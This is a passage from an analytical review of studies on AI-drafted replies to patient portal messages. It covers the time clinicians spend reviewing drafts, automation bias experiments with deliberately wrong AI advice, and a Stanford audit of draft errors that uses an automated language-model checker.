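The researchers analyzed 10,679 replies, about 2,300 of them from physicians who had drafts at the time. After adjusting for differences between the groups and for trends over time, they estimated that access to drafts increased reading time by 21.8% (95% confidence interval 5.2% to 41.0%). Reply time fell by 5.9%, but the interval ran from a 16.6% decrease to a 6.2% increase, so there may have been no change. Replies became 17.9% longer.

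The team had recruited enough physicians to detect a 20% cut in time, and the interval for reply time excludes a cut that large. The estimates amount to about six more seconds of reading and four fewer seconds of replying, based on the first group's starting medians. Drafts therefore made little difference to total time, at least in the first six weeks.

### What six seconds of reading could mean

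Tai-Seale and colleagues suggest that reading took longer because physicians had two texts to read, and perhaps because they were scrutinizing the drafts for invented statements. Either would be good for safety, since it would mean physicians weren't ignoring the drafts. Comparing a draft with the patient's message and chart takes time, so if reading time hadn't changed, it would have been hard to believe that anyone was checking much before starting a reply.

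Six seconds is enough to read only about 25 words, and two drafts reproduced in the paper are 103 and 160 words long. An average of six seconds could mean that physicians read about one draft in four from start to finish and ignored the rest, or that they glanced at the first lines of each.

The spread of reading times fits physicians glancing at the drafts slightly better than investigating them in depth. Before the first group had drafts, the quickest quarter of its messages took 11 seconds or less to read, and afterward that cutoff was 14 or 15 seconds. The cutoff for the slowest quarter rose only from 69 seconds to 70. It should have risen more if physicians had started to investigate the difficult drafts in depth.

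However, the log may have missed some of the checking. If a physician left the message to look at the medication list, selecting the message again would have restarted the timer. A physician could also click "start with draft" and check the text afterward. The checking would then count as reply time, where time saved on typing could hide it.

Some physicians did review drafts carefully. One patient had written about a holiday weekend, a trip to Thailand and a drug that had led to significant weight loss. The draft offered to prescribe a 1.75 mg dose that the pharmacy had in stock, though it recommended an appointment to discuss the change. It also promised to check the patient's records and say whether any tests were due. The physician kept the remarks about the holiday and the trip but replaced the offer with a question about the dose, which the physician considered fairly high, and the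 risk of side effects. The physician also reported reviewing the records and finding no need for tests before the appointment. The researchers selected this example, so it shows that such review happens but not how often.

In the physicians' survey, one physician who was enthusiastic about the tool still worried about "inaccuracies that I may miss due to busy workload." Another used drafts most when covering for colleagues, because those patients were less familiar and needed a less personal reply. But physicians also know the least about these patients, so they are less able to spot errors in the drafts.

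Clinicians in Groningen also read for longer and wrote faster when they started from a draft, taking about 20 seconds more to begin their replies. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues found no significant difference in total time, which was 153 seconds for replies that kept at least some of the draft and 157 seconds for replies written from scratch.

### Faster replies, slower turnaround

Reading and editing time differs from turnaround, which is how long a patient waits for an answer after sending a message. The message spends most of that wait in a queue.

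A *JAMA Network Open* study, summarized by Yesil, measured turnaround for 983,154 first responses to patients from 1,542 clinicians at Columbia University Irving Medical Center between March 2023 and May 2025. The hospital introduced Epic's drafting tool in December 2024. Adoption was associated with 8.6% longer turnaround overall, but turnaround was 29.5% shorter when clinicians used the tool to write a reply.

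Reading unused drafts can explain only part of the overall increase. If replies had typically taken ten hours, an 8.6% increase would be about 52 minutes, but an extra six seconds on each of 50 messages would add only five minutes. Rising message volume may also have contributed, since an observational study cannot fully separate the tool's effect from everything else that changed over two years.

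The 29.5% drop may partly reflect a tendency to use drafts for easy messages. Clinicians may also have answered a message sooner when a nearly finished reply was already there, which would be a real effect of the tool even if it saved no work.

The tool did not significantly change how much clinicians worked after hours overall, but it seemed to change which messages they answered then. For questions about test results that arrived during the day, using a draft reduced the share of replies sent after hours by 3.67 percentage points. For messages that arrived outside working hours, it increased that share by 4.52 points. Yesil suggests that having a draft makes it easier to reply from home. These results depended on how the researchers defined working hours, but if they hold, clinicians are doing some of their checking in the evening, and nobody has measured whether they catch fewer errors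 then.

The study did not measure accuracy, and a fast reply helps the patient only if it is right. The man with the sore calf may call the clinic or go to the emergency room while he waits for an answer. If a friendly message about ankle swelling arrives first, it could persuade him to stay home.

### Which edits take the most time

In the editing study that Xi summarizes, Poursoltan and colleagues found that clinical interpretation took the most time per message, while scheduling took the most time overall.

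For example, suppose a physician makes 20 edits to clinical interpretations in one week, at 90 seconds each, and 150 edits to appointment details, at 15 seconds each. The clinical edits would take 30 minutes in total, and the appointment edits would take 37.5 minutes.

This is encouraging because a hospital could save time without asking anyone to check clinical content faster. Scheduling errors can arise because the model doesn't have the clinic's calendar or rules, as in some of the Ohio State drafts. Better scheduling data could make many of these edits unnecessary. The 90 seconds spent on a clinical interpretation may be the most valuable part of the review, and a hospital that tried to reduce all editing time could end up cutting that instead.

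### How the Dartmouth researchers estimated editing

Timing clinicians is slow and expensive, so the Dartmouth team built software to estimate how much editing a draft would need. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* describes how the software compares an AI draft with a reply that a clinician wrote independently to the same message. It splits the clinician's reply into sentences and uses a language model trained for the task to find matching content in the draft. The clinician would not have to write the sentences that have a match, so only those without one count as expected additions. Draft content that matches nothing in the clinician's reply counts as an expected deletion.

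Take the amlodipine message again. The draft had three sentences: ankle swelling is a common side effect, the patient can take the pill at night and raise his legs, and the clinic can discuss other options on the 14th. Suppose a clinician had written this instead:

"Amlodipine often causes ankle swelling. But soreness in one calf and getting winded could mean a blood clot. Please go to the emergency room now. Don't drive yourself."

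Only the sentence about swelling has a match. The clinician would have to add three sentences and delete two. The draft covers one of the clinician's four sentences, so its recall is 25%. One of its own three sentences is useful, so its precision is 33%. The final score, called content-level edit-F1, is the harmonic mean of the two, which equals twice the matches divided by twice the matches plus additions plus deletions:

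2 × 1 / (2 × 1 + 3 + 2) = 0.29

The researchers interpret such a score as 29% less editing than with no useful draft, assuming that additions and deletions count equally.

The score doesn't depend on which sentence matches. A three-sentence draft that told the man to go to the emergency room, but included nothing else the clinician wanted, would also score 0.29, even though it could save his life and the original draft could lead to his death.

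Content scores were low for every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best commercial result, 0.26, with a prompt that described the kinds of content clinicians tend to include. Claude 4.5 Sonnet reached 0.25 without that prompt. GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, reached only 0.09 even with the prompt. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

However, a medically sound draft can still score poorly. Three clinicians each answered the same 40 messages, and the researchers scored one clinician's replies as if they were drafts for another. The average score was 0.24, about the same as for the best models. Experienced clinicians evidently include quite different things in their replies.

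The differences in content are more informative about safety. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies and about medications in 30%. Three smaller models, without special prompts or training, did so in 2% and 5% of their drafts. The models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts and a treatment plan in 82%, compared with 34% and 19% of clinicians' replies. A reviewer would therefore often have more medical claims to verify, and would have to notice when a draft should have asked a question first. After the researchers trained the models on examples that favored the missing kinds of content, 29% of drafts asked about symptoms, so this omission seems fixable.

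Dartmouth's news release gives an example in which asking the patient a question mattered. A 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux was worried about constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the medication might require changes to her diet, while the physician asked whether she might be pregnant.

### Does editing take longer than writing?

News coverage turned the Dartmouth estimates into claims about time and work. According to the release, physicians may spend longer editing replies than they would writing them. Shryock (2026) wrote in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* that drafts "often create more editing work than they save." In its headline, *Clinicians Rewrite Vast Majority of AI-Drafted Portal Messages*, JUCM presented the rewriting as something clinicians did.

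The study doesn't support these claims, because no clinician edited any of the drafts. The researchers compared the drafts with replies that clinicians had written separately, and Dartmouth's hospital network did not use AI drafting in live care. The release says a physician "replaced" the advice about diet with the question about pregnancy, which makes this comparison sound like an edit. Patient Care Online (2026) pointed out that the release reported no response times or prospective measurements of clinicians' time. The release lists editing time as a subject for future work.

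The 146,000 conversations the researchers collected can also make their evaluation look larger than it was. They used about 144,000 of them to train models, and their test sets contained 700 messages in all. They tested the commercial models on only 100 messages, which were partly synthetic to protect patients' privacy.

Taken at face value, the paper's main estimate even points the other way, predicting 25% to 26% fewer edits with the best models. But an edit count doesn't measure time either, because writing a sentence takes much longer than the second or two needed to delete one.

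A rough calculation suggests that editing even the best drafts would take about as long as typing a reply from scratch. In the 100-message test set, clinicians' replies averaged 70 words. Gemini's drafts covered 43% of the clinicians' content, or about 30 words, and only 20% of the drafts' content was useful, which implies drafts of about 150 words. Someone who types 40 words a minute would need 105 seconds to type the whole reply. Using the draft would take 108 seconds: about 38 to read 150 words, 60 to type the missing 40 and perhaps 10 to delete the rest. The draft would save time for a slower typist and add time for a faster one. This estimate leaves out time spent thinking or opening the chart.

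Direct measurements also tend to show little difference in time between using a draft and writing from scratch. The Indian eye surgeons took about as long to edit a draft as to write their own reply, and longer only when they had to instruct the model instead of typing. The San Diego and Groningen studies found no clear difference in total time, and the New York study found a small saving. Tim Burdick, a family physician and coauthor of the Dartmouth study, said colleagues report saving about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guessed that editing 75% of a message might take longer than writing it, and that drafts would give a substantial benefit only if physicians edited less than 30%. Editing can take longer than writing, but there is no good evidence that it usually does.

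The Dartmouth method probably also overstates how much clinicians would edit, because it assumes that drafts don't influence their opinions and that they would turn every draft into the reply they would have written themselves. The Boston oncologists barely shortened the drafts, though the replies they wrote on their own were far shorter.

### The conflict between saving time and checking

The San Diego medians show that physicians have little time to check a draft if it is to save them time. Before the trial, the median times were about 26 seconds to read a message and 70 seconds to answer it. A physician with a 100-word draft still has to read the patient's message, and then needs about 25 seconds to read the draft. That leaves 45 seconds to open the chart, consider what the draft might have left out, and edit before using the draft takes longer than writing a reply without one. A physician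 who reads the draft and sends it immediately saves most of the 45 seconds, and one who skims it in five seconds saves more than a minute.

A tool bought to save time therefore succeeds most easily when clinicians review drafts quickly. In the Indian study, unchanged drafts accounted for about 98% of the time saved. This isn't a problem if those drafts were correct. But a hospital that judges the tool by minutes saved can't tell a reviewer who quickly confirms correct drafts from one who approves everything.

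Better drafts need less time for corrections, but the reviewer still has to check whether a correction is needed, so the conflict remains. As models improve, checking will make up a larger share of the remaining work, and saving more time will require less checking. Checking less also becomes easier to justify as errors become rarer. At some error rate it would be reasonable to check certain messages less, just as hospitals don't ask a second doctor to reread every handwritten reply. Hospitals need to know that rate before they decide, and they can't determine it from the time data.

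The conflict is mildest for routine messages. To check a reply that confirms an appointment, a clinician only has to look at the calendar, so a short review may be complete. The conflict is also milder if a hospital wants drafts for reasons other than speed. Several San Diego physicians valued the drafts' kinder tone, and Guo and colleagues found that many clinicians felt less burdened even though objective time savings were inconsistent. Those clinicians may have felt less burdened because editing is less tiring than writing from scratch, or because they accepted drafts without working through the problem.

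Very few studies have measured both time and errors. The experiments with Indian eye surgeons and American retina specialists did. Drafts saved time in both, but the findings on harm conflicted. Both were simulations, and neither included planted errors, so they don't show how many more mistakes a reviewer would catch with another 30 seconds. The live studies in San Diego, Groningen and New York and at Columbia measured time without checking whether the sent replies were correct.

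A hospital could measure both review time and error detection by planting errors in test drafts and recording how long each reviewer spends on them. If reviewers who took 60 seconds caught more errors than those who took 20, that would suggest that extra time helps, though the slower reviewers might just be more conscientious. Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly assigning time limits, as they have in experiments with other kinds of AI advice.

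## Experiments with wrong AI advice and time limits

Studies of portal messages often attribute missed errors to automation bias and time pressure, but none of them varied either one. Researchers in other areas of medicine have done so, by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice or putting a countdown on the screen. Their participants diagnosed fictional patients, read mammograms, chose treatments for hypothetical sepsis cases or estimated the share of tumor cells in an image, but none answered patient messages.

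### Deliberate errors in ChatGPT's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to work through six written cases. They could choose to consult GPT-4o's diagnostic recommendations alongside their usual references. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

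Physicians given error-free AI advice averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The share of cases with a correct first-choice diagnosis was 18.3 points lower with flawed advice (10.0 to 26.6).

These averages cover all six cases. If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on physicians who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

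Haste is an unlikely explanation because the physicians had over 12 minutes per case. In San Diego, a typical message took about a minute and a half to read and answer.

Every participant had also completed a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate the models' output critically. This gives less reason to share Biro and Ratwani's hope that warnings in training materials will help. But the trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the damage.

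The trial also had no group without AI, so the 14 points combine automation bias with a second effect. Automation bias accounts for the physicians who would have reached the right diagnosis alone but were misled by the wrong advice. Others would have been wrong without AI too, and did worse than the comparison group only because they did not get correct advice.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians working in dermatology each answer 16 multiple-choice questions before seeing any advice. The physicians then saw a language model's answer, with passages from its sources, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in the 48 decisions where the physician had been right and the model was wrong, physicians gave up the correct answer 17 times, or 35% (95% interval 22% to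 49%).

Of those 17 reversals, 15 occurred when the physician thought a cited passage supported the model's answer. Physicians abandoned 15 of 23 correct answers with this apparent support, compared with 2 of 25 without it. The researchers did not randomly assign citation quality, and the groups are small, so the size of this effect is uncertain. The result is still a reason for caution about adding sources to portal drafts as a safeguard, because a passage about the right drug can make a wrong statement about that drug look verified.

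*Investigating physician trust in AI systems* describes an experiment with chest X-rays in which physicians were susceptible to incorrect advice whether it was labeled as coming from an AI system or from a radiologist. Physicians who sign replies drafted by nurses might therefore show some of the same deference.

### How much experience protects

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The radiologists believed that an AI product had suggested a rating for each one, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. They made the first 10 correct to build trust, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

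| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got over half of those mammograms wrong.

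Primary care physicians did better in a study of skin diagnosis. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; final version in *Nature Medicine*, August 2026) tested an AI tool with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. The physicians' accuracy held steady when the tool gave wrong advice with a convincing explanation, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

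That resilience weakened when the physicians saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own opinion. They deferred to it more, especially if it came with an explanation written by a language model. This matters for portal messages because the draft is usually on the screen when the clinician opens the message. Clinicians have some protection if they read the patient's words and decide what to do before reading the draft, but the software doesn't require this order. The protection is also partial, since the dermatology physicians had committed to an answer and still gave up about a third of their correct ones when the model disagreed.

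When the tool was wrong, explanations from a language model lowered lay people's diagnostic accuracy by about 21%. Patients are lay readers too, so they can't be relied on to catch errors in a fluent message that a clinician has already approved.

Experience with a tool may not correct misplaced trust in it. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, had 105 physicians treat 60 fictional patients whom an AI had supposedly labeled as highly or poorly responsive to a drug. The labels did not predict response, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians learned each patient's outcome immediately.

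They still gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others, a difference of 34 points (95% interval about 27 to 41, calculated from the published test statistic). Afterward they rated the drug as more effective in the first group. In a second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, so the correct effectiveness rating was zero for both groups. The physicians rated it 68 out of 100 for one group and 47 for the other.

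The disease was invented, so the physicians had no medical knowledge to check the labels against, and it was reasonable to trust them at first. But the physicians got far better feedback than a clinician gets when answering inbox messages.

### Bad advice that physicians improved

Wrong advice doesn't always lead to worse decisions. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested 228 American critical care physicians on up to six difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. The physicians chose a combination of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). An AI trained on hospital records gave advice on all but one case, and much of it was poor. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to see a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider,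 or a list of options to avoid.

Without AI, physicians chose a treatment that an expert panel considered optimal in 47.1% of decisions. With a single AI recommendation, they did so in 56.3%, although always following the recommendation would have led to an optimal choice in only 31.8%. The improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). Physicians given a single recommendation had about twice the odds of an optimal choice as those given a list of options to avoid (odds ratio 2.08, 95% interval 1.39 to 3.12).

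The physicians accepted some bad advice. They chose the exact treatment the AI recommended 26.8% of the time when they could see the recommendation, compared with 8.0% when they couldn't, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the recommendation was poor. But when it was poor, they also tended to move to a neighboring treatment, such as the next dose up, and those choices were often optimal. A few wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the case, and one said it felt as if someone were "watching over me judging my decision."

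This resembles what hospitals hope clinicians will do with a flawed draft, and it took a median of only 106 seconds per case. But the physicians were choosing among 14 to 16 treatments arranged by dose, so a poor recommendation could be one step from a good one. With the MedStar draft about stomach viruses, a physician could adjust the advice about fluids several times without getting any closer to the right reply, which was to send the child to the hospital.

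### Ten seconds per image

The clearest test of time pressure comes from pathology. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in each of 20 tissue images. The experts did this once alone and again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a 10-second countdown.

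The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum share of tumor cells needed for one kind of DNA test. They counted automation bias when an expert was correct without the AI but wrong after seeing its incorrect estimate. They measured reliance as how far the expert moved toward the AI's estimate, from 0 (no movement) to 1 (full adoption). An expert who first estimated 40%, saw an AI estimate of 20% and settled on 30% would score 0.5.

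| | No time limit | Ten-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Reliance on the AI | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct estimates reversed after wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those reversed estimates | 19.4 | 27.8 |

The overall rate of automation bias was about 7%, but this is not directly comparable with MedStar's two-thirds because it is a share of all AI-assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start. The dermatology study's rate would be 2.3% by the same calculation (17 reversals out of 736 decisions), even though physicians gave up 35% of the correct answers that the model contradicted.

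Some of the 38 reversals may also have been unrelated to the AI. Experts' estimates of tumor cells vary widely, so some answers would probably have crossed the 25% line anyway. No group estimated the same images twice without help, so the number of such answers is unknown.

More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Each step up a four-level scale, from under 5 years of experience to over 15, was associated with a drop of 0.06 in reliance (95% interval 0.02 to 0.09). Relying less would protect them from bad advice but could also lead them to reject good advice. Only two of the 28 participants had under five years of experience.

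### More errors accepted, or worse ones?

The pathology results suggest that time pressure made accepting wrong advice more damaging, but no more frequent. The number of reversals was the same with and without the countdown, but the average error in the reversed estimates was 8.4 points larger with it. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, an earlier report on the same experiment, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) also found that reliance within the reversed estimates was higher under time pressure, at 0.65 compared with 0.58.

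Both results are uncertain. With 280 estimates in each condition, the difference in frequency has a rough 95% interval of about 4 points either way, so the countdown could have raised the rate from 7% to 11% without the experiment detecting it. The difference in damage comes from two sets of 19 widely varying estimates, and the researchers did not test it for significance. Its interval is about −4 to 21 points, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations as if the estimates were independent.

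The increase in overall reliance is better supported, at 0.06 with an interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.11. This added reliance was not harmful on balance, because the AI's advice reduced errors on average, both with and without the time limit.

The distinction between how often clinicians accept wrong advice and how much damage it does also applies differently to messages. A tumor estimate can be wrong by 5 points or by 50, but the reply to the man with the sore calf either sends him for emergency assessment or doesn't. If it doesn't, following the draft more closely adds little harm. For a missed emergency, how often clinicians accept the wrong advice matters most, and the pathology experiment found no increase in that. For advice that can be wrong by degrees, such as a dose or the number of weeks before a follow-up visit, greater reliance could make the error worse.

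### How well the findings apply to an inbox

As in these experiments, clinicians answering portal messages read fluent text, most of it correct, and handle many cases. It is reasonable to expect that wrong drafts also lead some of them to abandon correct judgments. The size of the effect in the experiments can't be applied to the inbox, because the settings also differ, in some ways that would make the effect larger and others that would make it smaller.

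The AI advice in the experiments contained errors much more often than a hospital would tolerate in a live tool. It contained an error in half of the cases in the flawed-advice group in Pakistan and for 30% of the later mammograms. Participants had repeated chances to notice that the advice was unreliable, so the experiments may understate how often people accept an error when errors are rare.

Knowing the patient should help a clinician review a draft, but the written cases couldn't provide that knowledge. The patient's record also helps, but only if the clinician has time to open it. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, participants answered clinical questions unaided and then with a literature search system. Searching raised the share of correct answers by 29 percentage points under low time pressure but by only 10 under high time pressure. The experiment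 didn't involve AI, but careful reviewers also spend much of their effort looking things up.

Clinicians' freedom to ignore a draft may protect patients less than it seems to. The physicians in Pakistan could ignore ChatGPT, but the flawed advice still lowered their average scores. They also had to request the advice, whereas portal drafts appear automatically. However, a draft can't mislead clinicians who don't read it.

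The experiments also required participants to commit to a diagnosis, a treatment or a number. A clinician reviewing a message has to produce an acceptable reply, and can do so without considering what is wrong with the patient. Participants in the experiments could also see and dispute the wrong advice, such as a mistaken rating or an inaccurate percentage. None of the experiments tested advice that was accurate but left out the most important point, as the amlodipine draft did.

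## Stanford's audit of errors in used and discarded drafts

Chen and colleagues at Stanford compared the errors in the drafts clinicians used with the errors in those they discarded. Their study used real portal messages, whereas the experiments with wrong AI advice all took place outside the inbox.

The audit began with 246,588 message threads from October 2024 to January 2025. Removing duplicates and incomplete records left 146,681 sets from 11 specialties. Each set contained a patient's message, the AI draft and the clinician's final reply.

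### A list of 59 errors

Physicians and researchers first brainstormed codes for 37 types of error that a draft could contain. OpenAI's o3-mini model then used these codes to label errors in 1,000 of the message sets, and proposed 13 new codes for errors that didn't fit any existing one. A physician reviewed the results, merged duplicates and split codes that were too broad.

The final list has 59 codes in five domains: clinical reasoning, communication quality and readability, privacy and security, bias and stigmatization, and accessibility. The amlodipine draft would probably receive at least two, "missed escalation of care" because it doesn't advise the man to get an emergency assessment, and "omitted differential diagnosis" because it mentions only one cause for his symptoms.

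### How the checker works

The automated checker works in three steps, starting with a search of the archive for similar messages. Software converts every patient message into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. For a new message, the checker narrows the archive by physician, department and specialty, then ranks the remaining messages by cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two such lists point in the same direction. It selects up to five messages, along with the replies clinicians sent.

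In the second step, a language model receives the patient's message, the draft, information from the record and the five past exchanges. It assesses whether the draft contains any error and explains why. If it finds one, in the third step it receives the definitions of all 59 codes and returns the ones that apply, with a confidence score and a reason for each.

The past replies give the model a standard to compare the draft against. Offering an appointment next week may look reasonable by itself, but it looks less reasonable if the same doctor told earlier patients with similar symptoms to come in that day. A physician who examined the search results for 56 messages found them helpful about 86% of the time. The method is weaker when a doctor habitually leaves out a warning, because the doctor's past replies will make the omission look normal.

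### What clinicians used and what they discarded

The team ran the checker on 1,570 new messages. Clinicians had used 132 of the drafts, a low share even compared with the earlier deployments. The checker flagged 36 errors in the used drafts (0.27 per draft) and 989 in the 1,438 discarded drafts (0.69 per draft).

The types of error also differed:

| Error in the draft | Frequency in used drafts minus frequency in discarded drafts |
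|---|---|
| Incomplete response to the patient's question | −8.0 percentage points |
| Lack of empathy | −4.0 |
| Wrong patient data | −2.4 |
| Wrong name in the greeting | −2.3 |
| Missed escalation of care | +1.1 |
| Incorrect guideline or standard of care | +0.9 |
| No advice on what to do if symptoms worsen | +0.4 |
| Other possible diagnoses left out | +0.3 |

The researchers had expected this. A clinician who sees the wrong name in the first line will discard the draft, but a subtle clinical error is easier to miss. The MedStar physicians likewise missed a possible blood clot and a child's ketoacidosis in drafts that read well.

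The table also suggests that some omissions are much easier to notice than others, since incomplete responses had the largest drop. If a patient asks about a refill and a rash and the draft covers only the refill, the clinician can see the gap by comparing the draft with the patient's question. That comparison wouldn't reveal a missed escalation for the man with the sore calf, because he asked only when to take his pill.

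### How much 36 flagged errors can show

The difference in overall error rate between used and discarded drafts is probably not due to chance. At the discarded drafts' rate of 0.69 flagged errors per draft, the 132 used drafts would have had about 91 instead of 36. But the flagged errors were clustered. All 1,025 were in 307 drafts, an average of 3.3 each, so the 36 may come from only about 11 drafts. Allowing for that clustering gives a rough 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.44 errors per used draft, which is still below 0.69. This doesn't prove that clinicians screened out drafts with errors, since they may have used drafts mainly for simple messages.

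The increases in subtle errors are much weaker evidence. A difference of 1.1 percentage points amounts to one or two of the 132 used drafts, so one more or one fewer flag could have eliminated it.

It's also unclear whether the percentages are shares of drafts or of flagged errors. If they are shares of errors, a type of error could be "more common" in used drafts even if a smaller percentage of those drafts contained it. For example, if missed escalation accounted for 2 of the 36 errors in used drafts and 44 of the 989 in discarded ones, its share of errors would be 1.1 points higher among used drafts, but 1.5% of used drafts would contain it, compared with 3.1% of discarded ones. Clinicians would then have been avoiding missed escalations too, but less effectively than they avoided other errors.

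The audit suggests that clinicians filter out obvious faults better than subtle clinical ones when they choose which drafts to use. It doesn't establish that the drafts they use are more likely to miss an emergency than those they discard.

The audit also doesn't give a residual error rate, because the checker examined the drafts and not the replies clinicians sent. Clinicians may have corrected all 36 errors or none. The team had the final replies, so a follow-up could compare them with the drafts and count the errors that remained. This would be the most direct evidence yet of how well review works in a live inbox, although people would have to verify the checker's flags first.

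### The checker compared with one physician

To test the checker, a physician independently looked for errors in 100 of the drafts and found 102. The team compared these with the checker's results, both with and without the past replies:

| | Without past replies | With past replies |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's errors that the checker also found | 30 of 102 | 59 of 102 |
| Sensitivity (share of the physician's errors found) | 0.29 | 0.58 |
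| Flags that the physician did not share | 102 | 75 |
| Precision (share of flags that matched the physician's) | 0.23 | 0.44 |

With past replies, the checker found twice as many errors and raised fewer false alarms, but more than half of its flags were still wrong by the physician's standard. If the same precision held for the used drafts, about 16 of their 36 flagged errors would be real, and the checker would have missed others.

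The physician found at least one error in 57 of the 100 drafts. That rate can't be applied to the full set of 1,570, because the team chose half of the sample from drafts with flagged errors, and only about 20% of the full set had a flag. If the physician found errors in 40 of the 50 flagged drafts and 17 of the 50 others, the estimate for the full set would be 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 34%, or about 43%. If the split were 50 and 7 instead, the estimate would be 31%. These rates also count any error on the list, including a cold tone, so they are a poor measure of danger to patients.

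The same sampling overstates the checker's sensitivity. It underrepresented unflagged drafts, where the checker missed every error, and a rough correction for this puts sensitivity below 50%.

The physician and the checker also flagged different kinds of problems. With past replies, the checker flagged communication problems in 32 drafts, compared with the physician's 16, and often labeled straightforward instructions ambiguous or conflicting. It flagged privacy problems in 7 drafts where the physician found none. The physician found clinical reasoning problems in 54 drafts, and the checker in 36.

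The model's most notable weakness was local workflow, such as which requests go to a nurse or which forms need a visit. Many clinics never write these rules down. Newer models may reason better about medicine, but they can't apply a rule that isn't in the record or past replies.

In the published version of the study, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on a single physician and plan to recruit more. A single physician's ratings can be unreliable. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), one of three physicians rated 87.8% of the chatbot answers in one set unsafe, after rating 5.8% unsafe in another. The physician's explanations were nearly identical for 79 of the 90 answers, and the researchers excluded that physician's ratings for the set. With only one reviewer, they would have had no other physician's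 ratings for comparison.

### Software as a second reviewer

An automated checker can check every draft for the same errors, even at the end of the evening when a clinician may be tired. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, language models instructed to audit published cancer guidelines found invalid scoring formulas and incorrect definitions of tumor stages that human reviewers had missed. When the researchers asked the models only to update a guideline, the models tended to repeat existing errors, including an invalid clinical trial number. A hospital should therefore not assume that a drafting model will catch mistakes in the record it draws on, and may do better with a separate checking step.

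A reader can find many errors in guidelines by comparing statements. Missing advice is harder for software to detect, as Fox and colleagues found with clinical notes. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three language models as judges of whether chatbot answers to medical questions were complete. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen complete answer above an incomplete one. The judges scored 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, a hospital would still have had to send at least 90% of all answers to clinicians.

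Even when a model judge and a clinician both found an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing only 25% of the time. In one case, about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could drop on the abdomen. The model instead flagged the lack of warnings about conditions such as preeclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure. Both warnings are sensible, and another clinician might have preferred the model's. But such disagreement is a problem for any system that uses a checker's findings to rewrite drafts automatically, as the Stanford team eventually hopes to do, because the new draft could be longer and still lack the sentence the clinician considered essential.

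These results may understate what current software can do. The strongest judge was GPT-5 Mini, a smaller model from 2025. For one of the two sets of questions, the standard of completeness depended partly on grading by another language model. Checkers also do better on some other tasks. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, reports 66% to 96% agreement with human raters. It describes such tools as mainly useful for monitoring large numbers of outputs, with clinicians still reviewing them.

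High sensitivity brings false alarms. In the study with the inconsistent physician, the main automated judge caught every answer that most of the physicians considered unsafe. But it rated 44% of the 120 answers unsafe, compared with the physicians' 6.7%, so only 15% of its alarms were right. Such alarms are meant to make up for clinicians' loss of attention, but a clinician who saw this many false ones beside portal drafts might soon dismiss them all without reading.

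A second model may be able to clear some answers that the main judge rated unsafe. In 46 cases where the main judge rated an answer unsafe and a version of Claude Sonnet rated it safe, the two remaining physicians agreed with Sonnet every time. This step would help only if the second model did not also clear answers that were actually dangerous.

Hospitals can also use an imperfect checker without interrupting clinicians. It could run overnight on replies they have already sent, and auditors could review the ones it flags, plus a random sample of the rest to see what it misses. This would come too late for some patients, but a false alarm would take a few minutes of an auditor's time instead of reducing clinicians' trust in the checker.

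### Flagging the patient's message instead

Software can also check the patient's message for urgency before anyone considers the draft. This is easier in one respect than checking the draft, because the patient's message mentions a sore calf and breathlessness, while the amlodipine draft contains no sign of a blood clot.

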